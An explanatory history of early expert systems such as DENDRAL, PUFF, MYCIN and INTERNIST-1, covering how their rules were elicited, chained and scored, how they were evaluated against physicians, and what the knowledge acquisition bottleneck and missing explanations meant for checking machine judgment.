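# The knowledge acquisition bottleneck: expert systems, the Cyc project and the attempt to write judgment down as rules

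## Expert systems and the naming of the bottleneck, 1965 to 1980

An expert system is a computer program that applies hand-written knowledge of a specialised field to problems an expert would otherwise have to solve, such as reading a lung test or working out the structure of a molecule. A group at Stanford University, started by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, began writing one of the earliest in 1965. Computers of the time could already carry out long chains of reasoning, but they lacked the chemist's or the doctor's knowledge. Someone had to get that knowledge from the expert, write it in a form a machine could use, and then find and fix the mistakes. This work was slow and expensive, which limited what the finished program could do, and the problem became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

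Companies that built expert systems in the 1980s had the same problem, as did Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down everyday common sense. The problem matters again because today's AI systems learn their judgment from data, and people who want to check that judgment would like to see it written out.

### Rules, and how a program chains them

The two main parts of an expert system are the knowledge base, which holds the rules and facts, and the inference engine, the code that combines them to reach conclusions. The inference engine contains no knowledge of the subject, such as lungs or molecules. A rule is an explicit statement of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude or do this".

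The Stanford group built PUFF, a program that interprets breathing tests, with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) prints one of its rules together with one patient's readings. Rule 31 has four conditions. The patient's airways must be at least mildly obstructed, and the transfer of gas from the lungs into the blood must be at least mildly impaired. Total lung capacity must be at least 110 percent of the predicted value, and the share of air that stays in the lungs after a full breath out must exceed the prediction by at least 10 points. If all four hold, the rule concludes, with a certainty of 0.9 out of 1, that the obstruction is emphysema.

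The patient's lung capacity was 127 percent of the predicted value, and the share of air left in the lungs after a full breath out was 21 points too high, so the readings directly satisfy two of the conditions. The other two, obstruction and poor gas transfer, have to be inferred with further rules. PUFF graded obstruction from several measures, but this example uses two simplified rules with made-up thresholds: if airflow in the middle of the breath out is under 50 percent of the predicted value, conclude obstruction; if gas transfer is under 70 percent of the predicted value, conclude a transfer defect. The patient's values were 19 and 48 percent, so both rules apply.

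In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts and goes through the rules looking for any whose conditions already hold. Airflow of 19 is below 50, so the engine adds "obstruction" to its store of facts. Gas transfer of 48 is below 70, so it also adds "transfer defect". On the next pass, all four conditions of Rule 31 hold, and the engine adds "emphysema".

PUFF used backward chaining, which starts from a goal, here the question whether the patient has emphysema. The engine looks for a rule that ends in that conclusion and finds Rule 31. It checks the two conditions that are plain readings. "Obstruction" is not in the data, so establishing it becomes a subgoal. The engine finds the rule about airflow, which ends in "obstruction", and looks up the reading of 19. It does the same for gas transfer and then returns to Rule 31. The answer is the same, but a backward chainer uses only the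 rules and readings relevant to the goal, and at any moment it can print which goal it is working on and why it needs a given reading.

PUFF's builders reused the engine of MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program for diagnosing infections, and replaced its rules about infectious disease with 55 rules about lungs. According to Feigenbaum, no medical textbook recorded those rules. They came from one lung physiologist, and PUFF contained no other knowledge about diagnosing lung disease.

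### DENDRAL and the case for specific knowledge

The group's reason for emphasizing the rules over the engine goes back to DENDRAL, the program it began in 1965. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Understanding the Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, presented it as an attempt to develop machine intelligence within a scientific field, in this case mass spectrometry. A mass spectrometer uses energy to break the molecules in a sample and records the masses of the pieces. DENDRAL had to use that record and a list of the atoms in the molecule to work out how the atoms connect.

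Lederberg had devised an algorithm that lists, exactly once, every structure the rules of chemical bonding allow for a given set of atoms. At first it covered only molecules without rings. The list grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so DENDRAL worked in three stages. A planning stage looked for patterns in the data that point to particular fragments. A generating stage listed only the structures that fit those fragments and any other constraints. A testing stage predicted each candidate's spectrum, compared it with the real one, and ranked the candidates.

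Every cut to the list of candidates relied on a rule from chemistry. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), Feigenbaum gives the example of two oxygen atoms bonded to each other. Such compounds are unstable, so the program could discard that candidate and the whole branch of the search that followed from it. Other rules described which bonds break in the instrument and how often.

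The group needed Carl Djerassi, a leading mass spectrometrist at Stanford, to get these rules. The programmers got his attention by deliberately showing him poor results. Djerassi would call them stupid, and the programmers would ask, as planned, what he knew about mass spectrometry that they didn't. He then led them through one family of compounds after another.

From about 1966 to 1968, the group kept adding chemical knowledge in this way while barely changing the search method, and the answers kept improving. Feigenbaum summed up the result as "in the knowledge lies the power" and forty years later still called it the big idea of his career. The idea went against the usual practice of the time. The General Problem Solver, the best-known AI program of the early 1960s, had an elaborate general method but, by Feigenbaum's recollection, perhaps two dozen facts about the problem it was working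 on.

Feigenbaum's 1977 paper describes a hard case in which DENDRAL, using only its knowledge of mass spectrometry, would have been left with over 1.25 million candidate structures for one compound. When the group added a simple theory for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data, only the correct structure remained. Feigenbaum reports that this happened dozens of times.

The DENDRAL experiments only partly support the general claim that performance comes mainly from specific knowledge and only secondarily from the reasoning method. They varied the knowledge and held the method nearly fixed, so they are good evidence that knowledge mattered a great deal, but weaker evidence that a better method would not have. The method could be simple, but it still had to suit the problem. DENDRAL had the unusual advantage of a generator that provably missed nothing. When the group moved on to identifying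 submarines from underwater sound, it had no such generator. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that the old method did not work; the team had to borrow a different one from speech research.

DENDRAL could list structures for any molecule better than any person could, but in reading spectra it rivalled experts only for the few families of molecules whose rules the chemists had supplied. Within those families it was usually faster and more accurate than the experts, though a contest on spectra alone leaves out information a working chemist normally has, such as where the sample came from and how it was isolated.

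### Who called it a bottleneck, and when

The group concluded early that if a program's quality depended on its knowledge, a slow supply of knowledge would limit the program, so it tried to bypass the experts. Its Meta-DENDRAL program used rule induction, deriving rules by algorithm from decided cases instead of from interviews. The program took molecules of known structure with their recorded spectra and linked each peak to a possible break in the molecule. It then searched from the most general rule ("anything breaks off anything") towards more specific ones, keeping those the evidence supported. Finally, it merged duplicate rules and adjusted those that had counterexamples.

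Meta-DENDRAL worked on a small scale. In some tests it recreated rules that the experts had already given, and for one family of ringed molecules it found new rules good enough to publish in a major chemistry journal. But people had done part of the knowledge acquisition in advance. They had given the program a small theory (for instance, that double and triple bonds do not break), and years of work on DENDRAL had already settled the form of the rules it searched among. Feigenbaum had hoped that a line of research would follow, and called it "a tremendous disappointment" that nobody took it up.

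Feigenbaum's 1977 paper, a Stanford memo of that August that also appeared in the IJCAI conference proceedings, uses the word "bottleneck" in explaining why the group built Meta-DENDRAL. One motive was the recognition that "the acquisition of domain knowledge was the bottleneck problem" in building intelligent agents for applications. The past tense puts that recognition before 1977. Later authors often credit Feigenbaum in 1977 with calling knowledge acquisition the "critical bottleneck", but this conflates two texts, and the word "critical" does not appear in the 1977 sentence.

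The stronger phrase appeared in the first issue of *AI Magazine*. *The Stanford Heuristic Programming Project* (1980), credited to the project's staff rather than to Feigenbaum alone, listed five research problems and called knowledge acquisition "the critical 'bottleneck' problem of expert systems research". Feigenbaum's manuscript *Knowledge Engineering*, whose title is easily confused with that of the 1977 paper, also dates from 1980. A careful citation would therefore date "the bottleneck problem" to 1977 and "critical" to 1980.

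The 1980 sentence also begins with a condition that quotations tend to omit. The staff wrote that if the power of an expert system depends mainly on the quality and completeness of its knowledge base, then acquisition is the critical problem. The bottleneck claim therefore depends on the claim about knowledge that DENDRAL was supposed to establish. Of the problems Feigenbaum listed for knowledge engineers in 1977, only the shortage of trained knowledge engineers comes close to the bottleneck. The others were computer hardware, delivering systems to users, the lack of reusable software, and funding.

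### The working cycle and its price

A knowledge engineer questions experts and writes their knowledge in formal language. The name dates from 1968, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie called DENDRAL "epistemological engineering" and Feigenbaum shortened this to "knowledge engineering", which was easier to pronounce.

The engineers building PUFF sat down with the physiologist and worked through 100 real cases chosen to cover the range of disease. Each time they learned something, they encoded it as a rule, added it to the system and ran more cases. The physiologist then looked at the output and was "sometimes surprised, sometimes frustrated", Feigenbaum writes, by gaps, inconsistencies and wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the existing rules. The physiologist and the engineers corrected the rules and repeated the cycle.

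At the end they ran PUFF on 150 cases they had not used in writing the rules. Its diagnoses agreed with the expert's in roughly 90 to 100 percent of them, depending on the disease and on whether a difference of one degree of severity counted as agreement. The comparison did not establish whether the diagnoses were correct. By 1980 the medical center was using PUFF routinely.

Building the system took under 50 hours with the expert and under 20 weeks of engineers' work, which is remarkably little. At 40 hours a week, the engineering comes to at most 800 hours, or 0.4 of a person-year. Each rule therefore took less than an hour of the expert's time and less than 15 hours of engineering. But the field was tiny, the inference engine already existed, and machines had already turned the patient's breath into numbers. Nobody could assume that the time per rule would stay the same for a field that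 needed thousands of rules, so these figures don't contradict the same paper's use of the word "bottleneck".

### Knowledge that people cannot state

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in the 1950s and 1960s that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognize a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how, or ride a bicycle and give a wrong account of how to keep balance. Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what a person can use but cannot fully state. If expert judgment is largely tacit, interviews with experts will miss the most important part of it.

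Feigenbaum agreed with about half of this. In his 1977 paper, he described much expert knowledge as private because the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", not because the expert keeps it secret. This is why doctors and scientists learn by apprenticeship as well as from books. But he thought a patient second person could uncover this knowledge by working through many specific problems. He told the Computer History Museum that he did not believe in tacit knowledge at all. In his view, knowledge is tacit only until someone draws it out by interviewing the person about particular situations.

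The disagreement is about whether questioning can make tacit knowledge explicit. PUFF and DENDRAL support Feigenbaum's view for tasks where instruments supply the observations and the expert reasons from numbers or a list of peaks. In Polanyi's example of recognising a face in a crowd, perceiving is itself the skill. Even a set of rules that reproduces a physiologist's diagnoses nine times in ten may be a good reconstruction rather than a record of how the physiologist reasoned. That hardly matters to a lung clinic, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know why the physiologist reached a particular judgment.

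### Gaps, brittleness and upkeep

Even if the interviews go well, the knowledge base will still have coverage gaps, parts of the field for which no one has written an adequate rule. DENDRAL had a gap for every family of molecules outside the chemists' interests. A gap does limited harm when it is visible, as when no rule applies and the program reaches no conclusion.

Brittleness is a worse problem. A program is brittle when it fails badly, and without detecting the failure, on a case its builders did not foresee. According to the project's staff, PUFF had rules for three types of lung disease. If a patient had a fourth type but readings that met the conditions for emphysema, Rule 31 would fire, and the report would have the same format and certainty as a correct one. A physician might sense that something was unusual about the patient, but the program could not detect this unless someone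 had written a rule for it.

The PUFF figures leave out the work of correcting such failures. Writing a rule takes interviews, encoding and a few test cases, but someone has to maintain it for as long as the program is used, because the field changes and each new rule can alter what the old ones produce. PUFF's builders met this problem when rules they had already accepted led to wrong diagnoses. Any set of 55 rules contains 1,485 pairs that could in principle interfere with each other, and doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Most pairs never interfere in practice, but someone has to find the ones that do.

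Feigenbaum expected rules to make expert systems easy to maintain. The group had adopted them around 1967 because DENDRAL was becoming almost unworkable as new knowledge was added, and a rule containing one self-contained piece of expertise is simple to add or change. But the 1977 paper adds that writing knowledge as separate rules cannot make it separable if the field itself is not.

### The same question, asked of trained systems

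Feigenbaum wanted programs that could explain themselves. He argued in 1977 that if an intelligent agent cannot explain its activity, the question arises of who controls it, and that concern still applies. The builders of a rule-based program could provide explanations with little extra work. A list of the rules that fired shows what actually produced the decision, and an expert can read each rule and dispute it.

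A modern AI model offers no such list. It makes judgments using numerical parameters set by training, not rules that someone wrote. Nobody has to interview a physiologist to put the judgment in, but the people who oversee the system may need to get it out to check what the system does and why. They need checkable reasons, meaning stated reasons whose truth and bearing on the decision they can test with the time and resources they have. They also need some assurance that those reasons actually led to the decision. Whether anyone can write out learned judgment in that form is an open question, and the longest record relevant to it is the decades spent trying to write out human judgment.

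## Medical judgment written as rules: MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, 1972 to 1994

MYCIN, the Stanford program whose inference engine PUFF reused, recommended antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Edward Shortliffe, who was training as both a physician and a computer scientist, began it in 1972 with the infectious disease specialists at Stanford's medical school. Its task was harder than interpreting breathing tests. A laboratory needs a day or more to grow and identify the organism, and a very sick patient can't wait that long. The doctor therefore has to choose drugs on partial evidence, covering both the likely organisms and the dangerous ones.

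Feigenbaum prints one of MYCIN's rules for blood infections, Rule 85. It applies when the culture came from blood, the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory stain) and rod-shaped, and the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection. Its conclusion, with a certainty of 0.6, is that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and about 500 by the early 1980s.

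### Adding up weak evidence

DENDRAL's rules had been categorical, stating that a given bond either breaks in the instrument or does not. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's own account of the project, reports that MYCIN's physicians instead used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The team therefore needed a number for the strength of each rule and, because several rules could bear on the same organism, a formula for combining the numbers.

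Probability theory supplies such a formula, but the experts would have had to estimate two or more quantities for every rule. Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who had worked on DENDRAL, asked for only one. Their certainty factor is a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that whoever writes a rule attaches to its conclusion. Heckerman, in *The Certainty Factor Model*, calls it the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems.

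Two real meningitis rules, printed in full in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983), are enough to follow the arithmetic. Both apply only when the meningitis is bacterial and the evidence about the organism is circumstantial. Rule 543 also requires that the patient be taking corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the immune system, and concludes with a certainty of 0.4 that *E. coli* may be the cause. Rule 535 also requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic, and reaches the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.2.

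Suppose a patient meets both sets of conditions. For two positive factors a and b, MYCIN used the formula a + b(1 − a):

0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52

After Rule 543 fires, 0.6 of the distance to certainty remains. Rule 535 adds a fifth of that, bringing the total to 0.52. Applying the rules in the other order gives the same result (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52), and no number of positive rules can push the total past 1. When a rule's conditions were uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. If "the meningitis is bacterial" had a certainty of 0.7, the two rules' factors would fall to 0.28 and 0.14, which combine to about 0.38.

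The formula treats every rule as separate evidence, so it counts a fact twice when two rules rest on it. Weak evidence also adds up quickly. Ten rules at 0.2 each come to 0.89. Worse, the original version totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and subtracted the second from the first, so a single contrary rule could cancel many supporting ones. Eight or nine supporting rules might total 0.999, and one rule against, at 0.8, reduced the result to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so it dropped the conclusion. From about 1977, a revised formula divided the difference by one minus the smaller total, which gives 0.995 for the same evidence.

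Choosing the numbers was also hard, as team emails from February 1976 show. Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, wanted many small clues to add up, so he gave them factors such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. He had adjusted various rules until they worked with the 0.2 cutoff and the combining formula, and then kept to that scale. William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that nobody was sure how 0.05 differed in meaning from 0.1. He also thought that changing one rule's factor to suit the whole system's behaviour defeated the purpose of writing knowledge as independent rules. Jan Aikins, another team member, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging Yu's system. Aikins also passed on a Stanford professor's warning that specialists on the East Coast would probably reject Stanford's numbers, even if everyone at Stanford agreed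 on them.

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's certainty factors mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with every factor rounded to a coarser scale. With five steps, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended drugs in none. With three steps, the drugs changed in one case. With two, so that every factor became 0, 0.5 or 1, the organisms changed in nine cases and the drugs in three. Much of the argument over 0.05 and 0.1 had therefore been about precision that did not affect treatment. The team attributed this to one antibiotic covering many organisms, so the result does not show that rough numbers would work in a field where each diagnosis needs its own treatment.

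It is also unclear what a certainty factor means, which makes the reasoning harder to check. A few came from published statistics, but most mixed how likely a conclusion was with how dangerous it would be to ignore. Yu's rule for burned patients named *Pseudomonas* and left out several other organisms that infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A physician who disagreed with the certainty factor could not tell from the rule whether the disagreement was about frequency or danger.

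### A blinded test against specialists

An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections gave encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the study was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) addressed the possible bias by mixing MYCIN's prescriptions with those of human prescribers and concealing which were the program's.

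A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, deliberately including viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student. The treatment the hospital had given was the tenth set of prescriptions.

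The judges were eight specialists from other institutions who had published on the management of meningitis. For each case, they wrote their own recommendation and then rated all ten prescriptions, which arrived in random order and a uniform format. They did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge thought it equivalent to his own or a reasonable alternative. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

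| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases that at least five of the eight judges accepted (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

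MYCIN scored highest of the ten prescribers, with 52 out of 80, and the best faculty member scored 50. The statistical test showed that the prescribers were not all equally good, but with only ten cases it could not show that MYCIN was better than the best faculty member. The reasonable conclusion is that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the Stanford faculty.

MYCIN's most useful advantage was probably its thoroughness. Five of the seven failures to cover a treatable organism came from one case of tuberculous meningitis, where the clue was a week of headaches and other neurological symptoms before admission. MYCIN checked for that kind of clue every time. It also recommended few drugs. Like MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors never failed to cover a treatable organism, but they gave two or three antibiotics in eight of the cases, and in six of those one or none would have been enough.

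Even MYCIN, which scored highest, failed to satisfy the judges a third of the time, largely because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges. The other four had added a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. A team writing rules has to choose between such views, and the finished rule does not record the disagreement.

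MYCIN was never used on hospital wards, and this test gives little reason to blame its accuracy. Yu and colleagues noted that they had not studied whether practising physicians would accept the program, whether patients would do better, what it would cost, or what the legal implications were. One practical obstacle was that a doctor had to type answers to dozens of questions at a terminal, mostly about things already in the patient's chart, to get advice on two kinds of infection. A hospital would also have had to pay indefinitely for someone to keep the rules current. For one of the ten cases, the best drug combination had appeared only in recent issues of specialty journals, and MYCIN included it because a research group was still adding to the rules.

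### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN's builders expected doctors to want reasons as well as advice. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, argued that experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

Like PUFF, MYCIN chained backward from goals, so it could explain its reasoning easily. When the doctor typed WHY in response to a question, MYCIN found the rule that needed the answer and printed that rule in English. A second WHY moved one rule further up the chain. HOW went down the chain, from a conclusion to the rules and answers that had produced it.

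In a consultation that Clancey reproduces, question 23 is whether the patient is a compromised host. When the doctor asks WHY, MYCIN displays Rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up Rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. A third brings up Rule 543, the steroid rule from the worked example, which MYCIN was trying to apply. The doctor answers no to question 23, and MYCIN concludes that the patient has not had steroids without a separate question about them. If the doctor later asks how it reached that conclusion, MYCIN prints Rule 395 and refers back to question 23.

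Randall Davis, who developed this facility, also used it to address the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. He described his program TEIRESIAS in a 1976 doctoral thesis. When an expert thought a diagnosis was wrong, the program led him back through the chain of rules to the point where the reasoning went wrong, helped him correct a rule or write a new one, and reran the case to check the change. It also used the rules already in the knowledge base to build models of what rules on a subject typically contained, and drew on these models to suggest what a new rule should look like. TEIRESIAS helped experts repair an existing body of rules when it failed on a case, but someone still had to write the first few hundred rules.

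### The reasons the rules left out

When a user typed WHY, MYCIN printed the rules that had produced its question, so its explanations were faithful. When Clancey built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules, he discovered that these explanations were of little use to learners. He had assumed that students could recover the experts' knowledge from the rules.

Clancey's standard example is one of MYCIN's shortest rules: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls writing an essay about it in April 1975, three months after he joined the project. He understood every word of the rule but could not see why it was correct. Tetracycline settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, so doctors avoid giving it to young children. The rule includes only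 the age and the prohibition, and omits the effect on bones and teeth that connects them.

A doctor who knows that tetracycline stains children's teeth also knows when to break the rule against giving it to them. If the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, the doctor should accept stained teeth. MYCIN lacked the knowledge to work this out. Clancey gives another case, in which a form of meningitis that people normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area after freak winds carried the organism there. A doctor who understood how the infection spreads could make sense of this, but a rule based on whether the patient had been to the valley would give the wrong answer.

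When knowledge engineers asked physicians to justify rules that the physicians believed and followed, Clancey reports, "they very often can't explain why the rules are correct". The missing reasons were therefore not simply an oversight by the engineers. Some physicians offered justifications so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they had consciously taken. Psychologists were finding similar limits to self-report in their own experiments. The physicians' difficulty complicates Feigenbaum's view that patient questioning can uncover private knowledge. The questioning had produced rules good enough to match the Stanford faculty, but it had not reliably produced the reasons for them, and in some cases the expert may have learned the association without ever learning the reasons.

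The rules also hid the strategy of the diagnosis. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them, so it considered alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543. Other choices had a purpose that the rule language gave the author no way to state. Rule 535 checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, so that MYCIN will not ask whether a small child drinks. The author knew that children are rarely alcoholics, but the knowledge base contained only the order of the two conditions. Similarly, a physician might explain question 23 to a student by saying that a general question about the patient's defences can make several specific ones unnecessary, while MYCIN could only list the rules that led to steroids.

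Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three types. Support is the cause or fact that justifies a rule. Structure is how diseases and findings are classified, and MYCIN had so little of it that its knowledge base did not include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Strategy is the plan for deciding what to consider next. Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt the knowledge base as NEOMYCIN, giving it an explicit hierarchy of diseases with labels such as "subtype" and "unusual causes", and putting the strategy in separate rules that mentioned no particular disease. One of these rules is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." When bacterial meningitis is the current hypothesis, the program uses the label to find the unusual organisms, adds them to its list and works through them. It can then give the strategy as the reason for a question, and the same rule works for other diseases.

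This took many hours with the people who had written the original rules, because they had to reconstruct what each condition was for. It also left much implicit. The order of NEOMYCIN's strategic rules still reflected preferences that no rule stated, and none of the systems Clancey compared contained the support for its rules. There is also no obvious point at which to stop explaining a rule. A full account of the tetracycline rule soon involves the chemistry of bonding, and how much of that account counts as an explanation depends on what the reader already knows.

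Clancey could not simply replace the rules with the causal explanations behind them. Doctors cannot observe many steps in an infection, such as how the organism entered the body, and often infer them from the diagnosis. Physicians used causal explanations to check a diagnosis or deal with a strange finding, but in ordinary cases they went straight from the evidence to the conclusion. The rules for diagnosing efficiently may therefore have to be written separately from the rules that let a reader judge whether the diagnoses are sound.

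Looking back in 1993, Clancey added that making judgment more explicit can make it work less well. "Ask general questions first" is vague advice that fits many situations. If an engineer replaces it with exact conditions, such as the doctor being in a hurry and the specific finding being rare, the program needs data on how rare every finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry today. It also won't apply the advice when the conditions aren't fully met, even if the advice would have helped. Clancey had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

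### INTERNIST-1 and the whole of internal medicine

MYCIN covered two kinds of infection. At the University of Pittsburgh, Jack Myers set out to cover all of internal medicine, the diagnosis and treatment of adult disease. Myers had chaired the university's department of medicine from 1955 to 1970 and concluded that the field had grown too large for any one person to know. He had also noticed that busy doctors often missed unusual diseases they knew well, because they didn't think of them.

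In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers describes how the computer scientist Harry Pople got the knowledge out of him. They went through dozens of published cases with known diagnoses, and at each small step Myers had to explain what the information meant and why he was considering a particular disease. He compared the experience to psychoanalysis. Colleagues nicknamed the resulting program "Jack in the box".

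Pople's first program failed. Myers had brought in a lot of anatomy and physiology to help Pople follow his reasoning, so Pople put it into the program, which became very slow and kept getting stuck in loops. Myers came to think that a diagnostician draws on such knowledge in only a minority of cases. In 1972 they started again with INTERNIST-1, which had a much simpler design. To get a working program, the Pittsburgh team had taken out most of the kind of background knowledge that Clancey would later find missing from MYCIN.

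INTERNIST-1 kept a profile of each disease, listing the findings that occur with it. Each finding in a profile has two numbers, which Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) explain in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Fever in alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation, has an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4, because most patients with the disease have a fever, but so do patients with many other diseases. Each finding also has an import, from 1 to 5, which measures how important it is to explain the finding and is the same for every disease.

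INTERNIST-1 used these grades to score each disease. Each of the patient's findings that the disease explained added 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 points, for evoking strengths of 0 to 5 respectively. Each expected finding that was absent subtracted 1 to 30 points, depending on its frequency, and each finding the disease left unexplained subtracted 2 to 40, depending on its import.

A made-up patient has a history of chronic alcoholism (strength 2), jaundice (1), fever (0) and a particular pattern of white cells in a liver biopsy (3). These findings add 10 + 4 + 1 + 20 = 35 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis. Most people with the disease lose their appetite (frequency 4), but this patient has not, which subtracts 15 points. Another finding, of medium import and unrelated to the disease, subtracts 10 more, leaving a score of 10.

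INTERNIST-1 chose a diagnosis by its lead over rival diagnoses, not by its absolute score. It treated two diseases as rivals if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise, the patient might have both. If the top disease had no rival, or led its nearest rival by at least 90 points (slightly more than a single conclusive finding was worth), the program concluded that the patient had it. It then set aside the findings that disease explained and started again on the rest. If the lead was smaller, it asked more questions. It could not retract a diagnosis.

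In 1982, INTERNIST-1's knowledge base held over 500 disease profiles, about 3,550 findings and 2,600 links between diseases. It had taken 15 person-years to build, or about 60 hours per disease at 2,000 hours a year, including the time spent on the links and on defining the findings. Myers and his medical students read the literature on each disease and consulted other specialists, then chose the numbers by judgment, because most findings had no published figures. Miller and colleagues reported that QMR, the successor that ran on ordinary microcomputers, had profiles for about 600 diseases with an average of 85 findings each. With two grades per finding, that is roughly 100,000 judgments.

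A mistake in the profiles could do harm without anyone noticing. Myers names omissions as particularly troublesome. The program could not distinguish a finding that does not occur in a disease from one that nobody had entered yet, so it treated both as not occurring. If a patient had a finding that was missing from the profile, the correct diagnosis would lose points.

### Nineteen hard cases

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on case records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as diagnostic puzzles. In each, an invited expert discusses the case before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. The team had used many of these records to develop the program, so they chose test cases from 1969, a year whose cases they had not used.

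The researchers went through the first 42 cases of that year and dropped every one in which a major diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base, which left 19. They had expected a result like this because they estimated that INTERNIST-1 covered 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a hard case involves three of them, then even at 75 percent coverage the chance that all three are present is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 percent.

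The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses that pathologists had confirmed or that everyone accepted.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated definitely | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, as the leading possibility | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, a little behind the doctors who had treated the patients and well behind the experts who discussed them. That is impressive for such a simple points system covering most of adult medicine, but the result applies only to cases within the program's coverage. Excluding the other cases was a fair way to test the scoring method, but it hides the most common problem a doctor would have with a new patient. In 23 of 42 consecutive cases, the program could not have given a complete answer however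 good its scoring was, and the doctor would not know beforehand which cases those were.

INTERNIST-1's most frequent reasoning error, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. One patient had low blood potassium and a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. Low potassium helps to bring on that disturbance, but the disease profile did not distinguish causes from effects, so INTERNIST-1 treated the low potassium as explained and did not search for its cause. In another case it diagnosed a liver tumour when the patient had pancreatitis, because it could not represent which organ was pressing on the stomach. Like MYCIN's formula, it also counted related findings twice. A patient with raised levels of the bile pigment bilirubin in the blood usually has it in the urine as well, but INTERNIST-1 added the full weight of each finding to every disease that could explain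 both.

Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use. For its planned successor, CADUCEUS, they proposed to put intermediate states of the body between the findings and the diseases, so that abnormal bilirubin metabolism, for example, would count only once. This meant restoring some of the physiology that Pople had removed ten years earlier. QMR, which did reach practising doctors, kept INTERNIST's disease profiles and added an electronic textbook and more forgiving ways to enter findings.

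### Four diagnostic programs compared in 1994

By the early 1990s several companies and universities offered diagnostic programs for internal medicine. Berner and colleagues, in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994), compared QMR with Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients. The researchers entered each case into each program, using the vocabulary its developer had provided, and the program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The experts also drew up their own lists.

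No program was best on every measure. The correct diagnosis appeared on the list in 52 to 71 percent of the cases, depending on the program. This standard was more lenient than the one Miller and colleagues had applied, since a diagnosis anywhere on the list counted. On average, the experts considered only 19 to 37 percent of a program's suggestions relevant. The programs also listed fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable.

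Still, each program added, on average, about two diagnoses per case that the experts agreed were relevant and had not thought of. This is close to what Myers had wanted from a computer in 1970, a reminder of diseases that a doctor might not think of. It helps a doctor who can pick the two good suggestions out of a long list. Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, later gave written cases to 108 physicians who had access to QMR and found that they did better on the cases for which the program could supply good information.

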